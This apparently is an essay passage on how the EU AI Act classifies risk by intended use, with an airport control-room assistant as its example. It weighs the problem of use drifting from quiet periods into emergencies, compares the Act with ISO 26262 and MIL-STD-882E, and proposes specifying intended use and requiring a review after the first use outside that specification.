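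Under the draft, adding a human supervisor doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. This makes sense because people under time pressure often accept wrong advice. If human approval lowered the class, a supplier could avoid its duties by adding a review step that nobody had time to carry out.

One objection is that controllers who find the assistant helpful on quiet afternoons may start consulting it during busy periods, and eventually in emergencies. In the earlier example, adding 10 emergencies to 1,000 quiet occasions increases the number of uses by only 1%, but raises the expected harm from the assistant's errors from 1 unit to 5. A supplier that monitors only the number of uses would hardly notice the change.

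Supporters can reply that the Act covers more than what a supplier promises at the time of sale. It requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse and to monitor their systems after sale, and users who change a system's purpose can become providers. These are substantial safeguards, but they work best when someone clearly decides to use the system differently, and drift may involve no such decision. If a tool is not high-risk, its provider also has none of the high-risk monitoring duties that might reveal the drift.

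Critics also object that the AI Act gives a system the same risk class in calm and emergency use. An ambulance system is high-risk both on a quiet day and after a train crash. By contrast, ISO 26262 rates each driving situation separately, and the criticality index in MIL-STD-882E can change with the time available and the severity of the harm.

One reply to this objection is that the class only determines which duties apply. Once a system is high-risk, its provider has to analyse the risks in its different conditions of use, and Article 14 requires oversight that fits the context. A separate legal class for each situation would also be impractical, because a provider can't rebuild the software every time the traffic gets worse. This answers much of the objection for high-risk systems, but not for cases where a provider describes only calm situations and the system is never classed as high-risk.

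Classifying an assistant by its actual use would deal with drift better, but it is hard to decide when the class should change. Waiting until controllers had used it in an emergency would make the assessment too late to protect the first aircraft involved, while changing the class whenever an emergency was possible would make almost every tool in a control room high-risk.

A better solution is to keep classification by intended use but describe that use specifically enough to compare it with actual use. The supplier could state whether the assistant is suitable for fuel emergencies, heavy traffic and unusual weather, and the airport could record when controllers consult it. They could also agree to require a review after a controller first uses the assistant in a situation outside the description, before anyone uses it that way again.
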